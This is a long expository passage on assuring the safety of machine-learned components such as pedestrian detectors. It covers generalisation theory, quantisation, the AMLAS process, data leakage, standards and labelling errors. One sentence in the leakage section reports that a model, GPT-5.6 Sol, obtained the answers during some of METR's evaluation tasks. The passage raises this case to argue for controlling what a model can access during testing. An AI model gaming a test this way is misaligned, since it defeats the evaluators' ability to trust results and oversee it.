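Attention lets distant parts of an image affect each other directly. The network cuts the image into patches and uses learned weights to compute three lists of numbers for each patch i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The new description of patch i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of all the values. The weights aᵢⱼ come from a softmax over the products qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the lists, so the image determines which patches influence which. A detector could use this to connect a head above a parked van with the feet visible underneath it. A thousand patches need a million comparisons, because each query is compared with every key. Networks built from attention layers are called transformers. Wilson notes that, after training, vision transformers can follow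 shifts of the image even more consistently than convolutional networks, although their design does not force them to.

Deep neural networks can have too many parameters for a person to inspect. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) analyses image classifiers with up to 600 million parameters. Reading that many at one per second, without sleeping, would take 19 years. Language models can be far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token.

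### Features that nobody specified

In the worked example, one labelled image changed all six weights, and nobody decided what either hidden unit should respond to. Nobody decides this for the units of large networks either. Abrecht and colleagues write that training, rather than the designers, mostly determines which features a network extracts from its input. Researchers sometimes find units that respond to recognisable things such as edges or wheels, but the training procedure does not require a network to have such units.

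A single parameter has no meaning of its own. If we double both weights of the first hidden unit in the starting network, to 1 and 0.5, and halve its output weight to 0.5, the network still gives the same output for every possible input, although a reviewer comparing the two versions would find that three of the six parameters differ.

This is why engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters, and it also complicates repairs. If the team retrains the detector because it misses wheelchair users, the optimiser changes parameters that the detector also uses to detect everyone else, so the team has to retest it on everyone. Engineers also cannot easily guess where the weaknesses are. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, observe that people analyse a difficult scene in terms of lighting, objects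 and their positions, while a network works on pixel values. The network may therefore fail on inputs that do not look difficult to a person.

### One function in a vast number of pieces

With hand-written code, one test can represent many inputs because a reader can see where the program's behaviour changes. A ReLU network's behaviour changes wherever a unit switches between zero and a positive output.

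With the starting weights of the worked example, the score is x₁ − 0.25x₂ where both hidden units are active and 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ where only the first is active. Both units are active at the input (1, 2), but only the first is active at (2, 1). A small increase in x₂ therefore makes "pedestrian" less likely at (1, 2) and more likely at (2, 1). A tester who took careful measurements only around (1, 2) would see no sign that the effect reverses at (2, 1).

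Every network made of weighted sums and ReLUs has this structure, called piecewise linear. Its input space splits into finitely many regions, with one linear formula in each (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*). The two hidden units of the example give four regions, one for each combination of active and inactive units. A network with n units can have at most 2ⁿ regions, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units, according to *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020). *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites a result that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

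Actual networks have far fewer regions than the limit. The 2020 paper on local areas also reports Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) reports that, in small networks, harder tasks were associated with fewer regions after training. Even with proportional growth, there could still be a great many boundaries between two photographs of the same street.

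Nobody has a practical way to list the regions of a large network. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, which means that probably no method can do it quickly for every network. They also identify six definitions of "region" in use. Their example network with six hidden units has from three to seven regions, depending on the definition.

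The linear pieces still join at their edges, so the score never jumps, and inside one region a tester can calculate every other output from a single test and the slopes. But the tester doesn't usually know how far the region around a test image extends. The next frame from the camera changes millions of pixel values slightly, and may well be in a different region. Transformers are not strictly piecewise linear, because softmax is a smooth curve, but their slopes also vary from one input to the next, so a tester learns little more from one test of a transformer than from one test of a piecewise linear network.

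### Networks large enough to memorise

A network could in principle store its training examples like a lookup table and fail on new ones. Researchers long assumed that successful networks avoided this because something limited the functions they could fit. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption by training standard networks on random labels. One data set was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. Random labels leave nothing to learn, because one image's label carries no information about another's.

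The results below are for a network with 1.65 million parameters. Regularisation here means randomly cropping the training images and penalising large weights, two common ways to discourage the network from fitting noise.

| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| True, with regularisation | 100% | 89.05% |
| True, without regularisation | 100% | 85.75% |
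| Random, without regularisation | 100% | 9.78% |

The network trained on random labels memorised every training label but did no better than guessing on the test images. Its training used the same settings as training on the correct labels and took only moderately longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that a detector has learned anything about pedestrians.

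The experiment also undermined the standard mathematical guarantees. In classical learning theory, the error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most the training error plus a term that grows with the capacity of the model class, meaning how flexibly its functions can fit arbitrary labels. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is essentially the average success at fitting random labels, which is what Zhang and colleagues had tested. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the theory guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that the experiment makes it hard to argue that training only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the functions a network could represent, because the same training procedure reached functions that fit pure noise.

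A rough calculation shows how badly a naive guarantee fails. For a model that takes C bits to store and n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, leaving out a small correction:

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((C·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

At 32 bits per parameter, the CIFAR-10 network takes up 53 million bits. The last term is then about 19, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 1,900% on the error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

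### Why large networks generalise anyway

Wilson argues that the same formula explains the success of large networks if C is the model's size after compression. For the CIFAR-10 network, the last term drops to 0.5 if the file shrinks from 6.6 megabytes to about 4.5 kilobytes. On this view, a large network can represent almost any function but is softly biased towards simple ones, which have short descriptions. Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial that has powers up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a line, training gives a straight line, and it brings in higher powers only when lower ones can't fit the data. A 150th-order polynomial of this kind fits structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise perfectly, so this behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

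The preference for simplicity might also explain why adding parameters can help. As a model class grows, the test error often falls, then rises as the models become just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. A larger class contains more functions that fit the data perfectly, and the simplest of them may be simpler than any perfect fit in a smaller class.

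Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, and they hold whether or not the world is simple. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of individual functions, which depends on the language used to describe them, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to performance on new data. They accept that compression can give informative bounds, but only when the functions that fit the data compress well. Their objection seems right to me, though it limits only the explanation and the bounds remain valid.

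Anyone can compress a given network and compute what the formula guarantees for it. No theorem explains why a network trained on street scenes should compress well, which depends on what street scenes are like.

Recent generalization bounds are at least informative. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for language models and tests it on models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The bound becomes tighter as the models grow, provided the training text grows in proportion. In the paper's typical case, the loss per token on new text is at most 1.8 higher than the training loss of about 2, whereas random guessing would give about 11. The guarantee applies to a compressed and slightly altered version of the model.

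Than and Phan avoid such alterations. They divide the space of inputs into regions and compute a bound on the error from how the training images are spread across those regions. The bound was informative for all 30 of their ImageNet classifiers. For one large vision transformer with a measured error of 20%, it guaranteed an error of at most 30%.

That figure would be of little use in a safety case. Testing the same network on 50,000 new images and applying a standard formula would give an upper bound of about 20.6% on its error, with 95% confidence and without any theory of deep learning. Both methods assume that future images come from the same source as the ones already collected.

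### From the trained model to the code in the car

Developers often change a network after training it and before running it in the product. Training typically uses numbers with 16 or 32 bits. To save memory, time and energy, a converter program may then quantise the network, replacing these numbers with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. With a step of 0.01, for example, the weight 0.3255 becomes the integer 33, which stands for 0.33. Developers may also prune the network by setting some of its weights to zero. Each change is small, but it alters the function the network computes, and most of the evidence may be about the function before the change.

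*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured the effect of conversion on four image classifiers and a text classifier, using four common converters. None of the 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers changed any decisions, but the 8-bit conversions did. One 8-bit conversion of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, changed 4.07% of its decisions on 7,854 images but lowered accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, because it corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. The remaining changes, about a hundred, replaced one wrong answer with another.

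The converter also needs sample inputs to choose the range that the integers cover. When Rane repeated the ResNet-50 conversion with a different sample of 256 images, the two 8-bit versions disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. A record that names only the original network and the converter therefore does not identify the function that runs in the car. On two networks designed for mobile devices, the 8-bit conversions reduced accuracy by 2.6 to 84 percentage points, which an ordinary accuracy test would catch.

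Language models show similar effects. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that most quantisation methods changed accuracy by at most 1%, but 4-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 flipped 3 to 8% of answers. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model changed 1,000 decisions (3.2%) with no measurable loss of accuracy. Just running the model on different software changed about 155 decisions, so some of the apparent effect of quantisation can come from software differences.

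Where accuracy held up, Rane found that the changed decisions were mostly close calls. In a typical case, the original ResNet-50 gave an image a probability of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and an 8-bit version reversed the order. This suggests checking a converted network on a small set of images that were close calls for the original. Rane took the 200 training images on which the original network's decisions were closest and compared the decisions before and after conversion. At least one of these 200 decisions changed in each of the 40 converted image classifiers that had changed 0.5% or more of decisions on the full test set.

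Rane is an independent researcher, the experiments ran on desktop-type processors, and none of the networks was a detector. For a pedestrian detector, the close calls probably include people who are far away, badly lit or half hidden. A team that converts its network would have good reason to compare the two versions on those images and to repeat its safety tests on the version that will run in the car.

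## The development process, from requirements to operation

A team building a pedestrian detector makes most of the decisions that its safety case must justify before it converts the network for the car. It decides how well the detector has to perform, which images to train it on, which of many trained versions to keep, and how to test that version. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps the team gather evidence for these decisions as it makes them. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. It is mainly intended for supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, which fits a pedestrian detector.

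| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | the car's safety requirements; descriptions of the car, the detector and the surroundings | safety requirements for the detector | the argument linking them to the car's hazards |
| 2. Requirements | the detector's safety requirements | requirements measurable on a model | results of expert review or simulation |
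| 3. Data management | the model requirements | data requirements and three data sets | a log of how the team collected and altered the data; checks against the data requirements |
| 4. Model learning | the model requirements, development data and internal test data | one chosen model | a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | the chosen model, the model requirements and verification data | a result for each requirement | the results; a log of how the data stayed hidden from developers |
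| 6. Deployment | the verified model; driving scenarios | a detector working in the car | integration test results; logs of assumptions and expected errors |

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template for that stage's part of the safety argument. The whole process yields 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

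### From "brake in time" to a score

In the first stage, the team works out how much of the car's safety depends on the detector. Suppose the car is allowed to fail to brake for a person at most once in ten million kilometres, and it meets someone who requires emergency braking once in 100,000 kilometres. The detector can then miss at most one such person in a hundred. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) reason similarly about a stop-sign detector. They suggest taking the number of signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles, then allowing for how many signs a car passes in that distance.

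The required detection distance depends on how the rest of the car works. Full braking has to start when the time to collision falls below 1.4 seconds. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), the car is then just under 20 metres from the pedestrian. Suppose the camera records ten frames per second, and the hand-written code acts only if the detector has found the person in at least three of the last five frames. The car travels about 7 metres while it collects five frames, so the detector has to work from about 27 metres. With a small margin, the requirement might be to detect any pedestrian in the car's path within 30 metres, in 95% of frames.

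Whether 95% is enough depends on how misses in successive frames are related. If they are independent, the detector finds a person in fewer than three frames out of five only 0.12% of the time, well inside the limit of 1%. But a person in a dark coat looks almost the same a tenth of a second later, so a network that missed them once will probably miss them again. In the worst case, where the detector finds a person in every frame or in none, the car misses 5% of people, five times the limit. Both cases meet the same requirement because it is measured in frames, while the hazard concerns people. Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which a detector with 80% accuracy relies on a majority vote over several frames. By the same arithmetic, a vote over five frames raises 80% to 94% if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 80% if they always occur together.

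Paterson and colleagues set three requirements for their stop-sign detector. It must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. At ten frames per second, the second requirement would allow up to 360 false detections an hour, which the code downstream would have to filter out.

In the second stage, the team turns these requirements into quantities it can compute from labelled images. Paterson and colleagues replace all three with a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90. The intersection over union of a predicted box and the labelled one is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The prediction counts as correct if this ratio exceeds a set threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the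 detector finds. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the object classes.

This translation loses several things:

- **Distance.** The score contains no metres. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, a box may be up to 10% too large in either dimension. If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, such a box makes a person 30 metres away appear to be 27 metres away, an error of more than twice 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues expect the team to calculate distances from the images to justify its threshold.
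- **The kind of error.** A detector can keep the same mAP while missing more people and raising fewer false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that relying too much on one measure can produce a system that meets its acceptance criteria and still behaves in unintended ways. The 2025 example seems open to that objection.
- **Conditions.** A further requirement demands the same mAP over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The ranges give 1,728 combinations. The wording leaves open whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each of them or only on average, and a detector that fails in heavy fog could pass the second test.
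- **Time.** A model has no speed until it runs on a particular computer, so the team has to carry any requirement about reaction time forward to the last stage.

Paterson and colleagues themselves list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question. The method also depends on the car's own requirements being right. If the car's makers have forgotten pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as Uber had, the team can complete every stage without noticing the omission, unless someone questions the original hazard analysis.

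### Three data sets and a loop

Machine-learning developers usually divide their data into a training set to fit the parameters, a validation set to choose between versions of the model, and a test set to estimate final performance. AMLAS groups the training and validation sets as development data and divides the test set into internal test data and verification data. Developers use the internal test data to evaluate candidate models. Other people collect the verification data and keep it hidden until the developers consider a model ready for release.

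Developers need a validation set to choose hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the penalty on large weights. They train versions of the model with different settings and compare the versions on this set. Four possible values for each of five settings give 1,024 combinations, so teams usually try only some of them. They also watch for overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training images while getting worse on others. A common remedy is early stopping, which ends training when further steps bring no worthwhile gain.

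Tuning often leaves several candidates that meet every requirement. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting their misses against their false detections and discarding any candidate that another beats on both. To choose among the rest, the team has to decide how many false detections it would accept to avoid one miss. The model development log should record the choice and the reason for it, because nobody could reconstruct either from the model's parameters.

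The verification team looks for realistic situations that make the detector fail, such as a half-hidden person in fog and low light. The team's data need not be balanced, and hard cases will be far more common in it than on the road. A detector that finds 90% of the people in this data may therefore do much better in ordinary traffic, so a risk calculation cannot use 90% as the detection rate for ordinary driving.

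When a detector fails a test, developers cannot find a faulty line of code and correct it. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers find that many of the misclassified images show bright sunlight, so they go back to stage three and collect more sunny images. After other failures, a team may go back to the requirements, for instance if no model can meet them with the available camera.

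The loop makes it harder to keep the verification data hidden from developers. They need to know something about a failure to fix it, but if they receive the failed images, they can produce a version that passes on those images and fails on similar ones. The verification team can instead describe the kind of failure, such as "people half hidden by parked cars at dusk", and collect new images of that kind before testing again. This takes time and money on every pass, so teams are always tempted to reuse the old set.

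### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test data enters the model's development, which makes the test result look better than it should. It can happen by accident, and with video it happens unless developers prevent it. A five-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 150 frames. If a program randomly puts 80% of them in the training set and 20% in the test set, about 96% of test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A car moving at 10 metres per second covers only 33 centimetres between consecutive frames. A network that can memorise its training images can score well on such a test by recognising the scene, so the score is weak evidence of how it will perform on people it has never encountered.

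The remedy is to assign whole recordings to one set or the other. That may not be enough, because two recordings of the same street can show the same parked cars and even the same pedestrian. A cautious team therefore divides its data by route or town.

Processing the data before dividing it creates similar problems. In another example from the York guidance, a team rotates each chest X-ray in steps of one degree, up to 15 degrees, to make a classifier less sensitive to the patient's position. If the team divides the images only afterwards, most test images will have slightly rotated copies in the training set. Filling in missing values can also leak information. In the guidance's example, a team estimates missing blood pressure readings from age, using a formula fitted only on the training set. If the team fitted the formula on all the patients, the test patients would influence the model's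 training inputs.

Developers can also leak information through their own choices, without training on a single test image. Suppose they produce 100 versions of a detector, each of which would find 90% of pedestrians in the long run, and compare them on a test set of 1,000 people. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.0095

or about one percentage point. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 92.4% on average. The team could then report that it has met a requirement of 92% with a detector that does not meet it. In practice the effect is smaller, because versions trained on the same images tend to miss the same people. It grows slowly with the number of comparisons, and the team needs a test set four times as large to halve it. A test set used for the first time, after all the choices, has no such bias.

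Leakage is widespread in research that uses machine learning for prediction. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 17 fields in which researchers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. Their online list had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers by 2024. These counts depend on where people have looked, so they don't give the share of papers affected. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in studies that predict civil war, complex models no longer did substantially better than logistic regression.

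A general-purpose model that can use a computer may get the answers during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on some of METR's tasks. Dividing the data carefully does not prevent this, so testers also have to control what the model can access while it works.

### Into the car

In the last stage, the team installs the model in the car and tests whether the car still meets its requirements. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, so the team repeats its verification on that computer.

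The team also records the assumptions behind the detector and has the car check them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a detector intended only for daylight, in a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. This works only if the driver is ready to take over, and the crash in Tempe showed how dangerous it can be when the driver isn't. Under the guidance, engineers should consider automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine too readily, when they decide how much responsibility for safety to give the human.

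Hand-written code can compensate for some of the detector's errors. People don't vanish, so if the detector finds someone and then misses them for a few frames, the car can assume they are still there. This would not help if the detector never finds the person.

Using the system can expose hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues report that this happened with an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue on the map it showed to clinicians. The developers had not listed this as a hazard and had to reopen the analysis from the first stage.

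There is still little evidence on whether AMLAS makes systems safer. Teams have applied it to systems including a wildfire alarm and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, and these cases show that people can carry out the process. Paterson and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual, with an illustrative example, and are running further case studies.

### Aviation and car standards

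AMLAS is voluntary guidance. Regulators and standards bodies have been writing documents of their own, and in aviation most of these are unfinished.

Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, working down one side from requirements to detailed design and up the other through tests at each level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added a second V for the learned component, which makes a W. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) explains that this W-shaped process runs in parallel with the ordinary V. The W adds requirements for the component, data management, model training and checks of generalisation and robustness, with loops between training and testing. The work follows much the same order as in AMLAS, but an AMLAS team writes an argument that starts from the hazards, while an applicant to EASA shows that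 it has met a list of objectives.

The same paper repeats a criticism from earlier work that the general process is sound, but that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and others not at all. Relying on empirical verification is not a very serious problem, since engineers accept test results as evidence for many things. Objectives that nobody can verify are a more serious problem, because an applicant cannot honestly claim to have met them. Completeness of the data may be one such objective. MLEAP, a research project that EASA initiated, found that to estimate whether data are complete and representative, a team needs to know the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena involved. No one knows these things about pedestrians.

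The joint SAE and EUROCAE draft, ED-324/ARP6983, is narrower. It covers only frozen supervised models at DAL C or below, so an applicant whose hazard assessment gives a higher level cannot use it. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. Paterson and colleagues argue that a safety claim differs from a performance claim because it depends on the system and its surroundings. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because the draft takes its thresholds from system-level requirements, though this means someone else has to get those thresholds right.

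ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles. It deals mainly with machine learning but, according to ISO, does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. A team with a pedestrian detector can use it to structure its claims, but will need to find evidence specific to its network elsewhere.

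EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and add the framework to the regulations for each branch of aviation. A paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities lists the first notice, still as a proposal, and does not mention a second. EASA (2026) has also released a third issue of its concept paper for comment, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present.

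The aviation standard has also been delayed. The committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot in 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's undated web page, gives a target date of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Field | Status in autumn 2026 |
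|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | any | available since 2021; voluntary |
| EASA concept paper, with the W-shaped process | aviation | second issue published March 2024; comments on the proposed third issue closed 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | aviation | proposed 10 November 2025; not shown as adopted in EASA's September 2026 paper |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | road vehicles | first edition published December 2024 |
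| ED-324/ARP6983 | aircraft and air traffic systems | draft |

### Retrained and supplied models

After release, the team will want to retrain the detector on data its cars have collected. Under AMLAS, the deployment stage applies to every update as well as to the first installation. The detector's safety requirements still apply if the car and its ODD have not changed, but the old test results do not apply to the retrained detector.

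The team has to compare the new version with the old one case by case, as with a converted network. Testing each new version on the same verification set also brings back the problem of reuse, because developers learn a little from each round. Four updates a year for five years would mean 20 rounds. Images from the customers' cars can cause further leakage if some of them show the streets where the verification team filmed.

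Aviation has made less provision for updates. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* notes that the company Daedalean tried out the W-shaped process with EASA on landing guidance and traffic detection, but its two reports left post-certification changes for later work. The paper proposes adding an operations phase to the W, in which information from service leads to a new round of development. It also points out that aircraft hardware cannot change as often as software, so each new model has to run on the existing computer.

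Few teams start with random weights. In the example from Paterson and colleagues, developers start with a network from an autonomous truck because the driving scenes are similar, and they record this reason in the development log. The similarity is a good reason to expect faster training but weaker evidence for safety. For instance, the truck's camera sits higher, and the network may have learned to detect people mainly where they appear in the image from that height.

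If a supplier does not disclose the data it used to train the network, the team cannot complete the data stage for that training. The team does not know who labelled the images, what rules they followed, or which kinds of people the images leave out. It also cannot rule out leakage, since a large collection of images from the internet may well include public test sets. The team can ask the supplier for records, and it can verify the finished detector on images that it collected after the supplier's training ended and never published. If those images are good, this fairly tests the detector in the situations they cover. For other situations, the team has neither test results nor a description of the supplier's training data.

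General-purpose models make this harder. If a team uses one through a supplier's online service, the supplier may replace the model without the team retraining anything, so the contract has to keep the version fixed or give the team time to repeat its tests. Paterson and colleagues state that their method covers traditional components, such as convolutional networks for classification, rather than generative models such as large language models.

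## Dependence on training data

A team that cannot see a supplier's training data is missing the nearest thing a learned component has to a specification. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate this with an intersection. For software that plans a route through it, an engineer can list the lanes, signs, traffic lights and road users. For a detector that works on camera images, the list would also have to include the light, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view, and the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. Developers therefore describe what they can in words and convey the rest through training examples.

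Dependence on training data makes the semantic gap between intended and specified function a practical problem. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* traces the gap to three causes. The surroundings are complex and unpredictable, so are the system and the people who interact with it, and people hand over decisions to a machine that lacks their understanding of the context. A driving instructor who tells a pupil to watch for pedestrians does not have to add that someone crouching to tie a shoe is one. A detector learns only from its training examples, and if none of them shows a person crouching, whether it detects one is left to chance.

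The same paper writes the requirement as a contract. For every input i that meets the assumptions A about the ODD, the model's output must meet the guarantees G. No real detector manages this for every input, so the claim has to be about a rate:

failure rate = Σᵢ p(i) · F(i)

The sum runs over the inputs that meet A. F(i) is 1 if the output breaks the guarantees and 0 otherwise, and p(i) is the probability of meeting input i on the road. Because p is unknown, the team instead counts failures on n test images, which amounts to giving each image a probability of 1/n.

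Suppose a detector misses 1% of people by day and 10% at night. If 10% of the people in the test images appear at night, the measured miss rate is 1.9%. If 30% of the people the cars encounter appear at night, the miss rate on the road is 3.7%. The detector is the same, but the test images underrepresent people at night. Training images have to show what the detector should find, and test images have to represent the road. Either set can fall short in several ways.

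### Rare situations

Most of what a car's camera records is ordinary driving. Willers and colleagues describe a "long-tail problem", in which a huge number of driving situations are each very unlikely but may be dangerous. Recording them all by chance would take an impractical amount of driving. The few that are recorded have little influence on training, because the loss is usually an average over all examples.

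Suppose a training set contains 9,990 people who are walking or standing and 10 who are lying in the road. The optimiser could arrive at either of two detectors, with these losses per person:

| | Walking or standing | Lying in the road | Plain average | Average with weight 100 on people lying down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.102 | 0.300 |
| Detector B | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.130 | 0.151 |

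Both detectors give a typical walker a probability of about 0.9 of being a pedestrian. For a person lying in the road, A gives 0.10 and B gives 0.70. A safety engineer would choose B, but the plain average is lower for A, so ordinary training favours A. The team can change this by weighting each example by severity:

L_w = Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

With a weight of 1 for walkers and 100 for people lying down, B has the lower loss. B's loss drops below A's when the weight for people lying down passes about 15. Abrecht and colleagues note that developers can get a similar effect by changing how often each kind of example appears in training. Showing each of the ten images a hundred times is equivalent, on average, to giving it a weight of 100.

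Weighting cannot add information that the ten images do not contain. A network that can memorise a million random labels can also memorise ten people, and its weighted loss would then be very low even if it missed the next person lying in the road. The choice of 100 also needs to be justified, because detector B is slightly worse on people who walk, and there are 999 times as many of them.

The shortage affects testing too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier of skin conditions whose test set had about 4,100 images. Only 109 of them showed type V skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). If the classifier were right on 70% of those 109 images, its true accuracy for patients with type V skin could plausibly be between 61% and 79%.

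The obvious remedy is to plan the data collection, which Willers and colleagues propose doing in two steps. The team first lists the factors that matter in the ODD, such as weather, road type, object types, camera mounting tolerances and sensor ageing, and checks that the data contains each variation as often as planned. It then searches the raw data for gaps that the list missed, for instance by compressing the images with a type of autoencoder and sampling from the compressed descriptions. The second step is necessary because the network processes pixels, not the listed factors. Willers and colleagues concede that it is hardly possible to know in advance which rare situations are critical for a network.

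Planned collection also changes how often each group appears in the data, so the overall score no longer estimates performance on the road, as with the verification team's hard cases. The team can instead report a miss rate for each group and combine the rates, weighting each by how often the group appears in real traffic. This requires knowing how often the cars meet wheelchair users, which people can count.

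Synthetic images can also fill gaps. A rendering program can put a person in the road without endangering anyone, and the label is exact because the program placed the person there. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* acknowledges this advantage but warns that the images may not match the real surroundings closely enough, so unknown triggering conditions may stay hidden. Abrecht and colleagues prefer varied real-world recordings because they also capture details that nobody thought to specify.

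Both papers argue this point without measuring it, and how strongly it applies must depend on the quality of the renderer. A team can test it on its own detector by training one version with the synthetic images and one without, then comparing them on real images of the same situation. The test requires some real images of people lying in the road, but far fewer than training would.

### Wrong labels

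Annotators also make mistakes, which distort both training and testing. If an annotator overlooks a pedestrian in a test image, a correct detection of that pedestrian counts as a false alarm.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how common such mistakes are in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They worked in two steps to avoid checking every label by hand:

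1. A model predicted the label of each example without having trained on that example. A program then flagged the labels that looked improbable in the light of these predictions.
2. Five paid workers looked at each flagged example, or at a sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

On average across the collections, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels. The resulting error rates vary widely:

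| Collection | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 0.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 categories | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average over all ten is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels the program did not flag. Some of the "errors" are images with no single right answer. Of the 2,916 wrong labels in ImageNet, the workers agreed on one better label for 1,428. For the rest, they saw both suggested categories, saw neither, or could not agree.

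With 3.3% of the test labels wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 96.7%, while one that reproduced all the annotators' mistakes would score 100%. Northcutt and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect. On the mislabelled images, large networks matched the original wrong labels more often than small networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting ImageNet's labels did not change the ranking of the models, but ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images had increased by just 6%.

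Northcutt and colleagues therefore recommend correcting at least the test labels. Their method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the object's true class. This is reasonable for a tiger, which people are more likely to label as a cheetah than as a CD player. It fits street scenes less well, because annotators probably overlook mostly people who appear small, dark or half hidden.

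The method also has trouble detecting consistent mistakes. If the labelling instructions leave out wheelchair users, the model's predictions match the labels and the program flags nothing. ImageNet's error rate does not apply to boxes drawn around pedestrians, but Abrecht and colleagues report that labelling errors are a known problem in driving data too.

### Data from a different source

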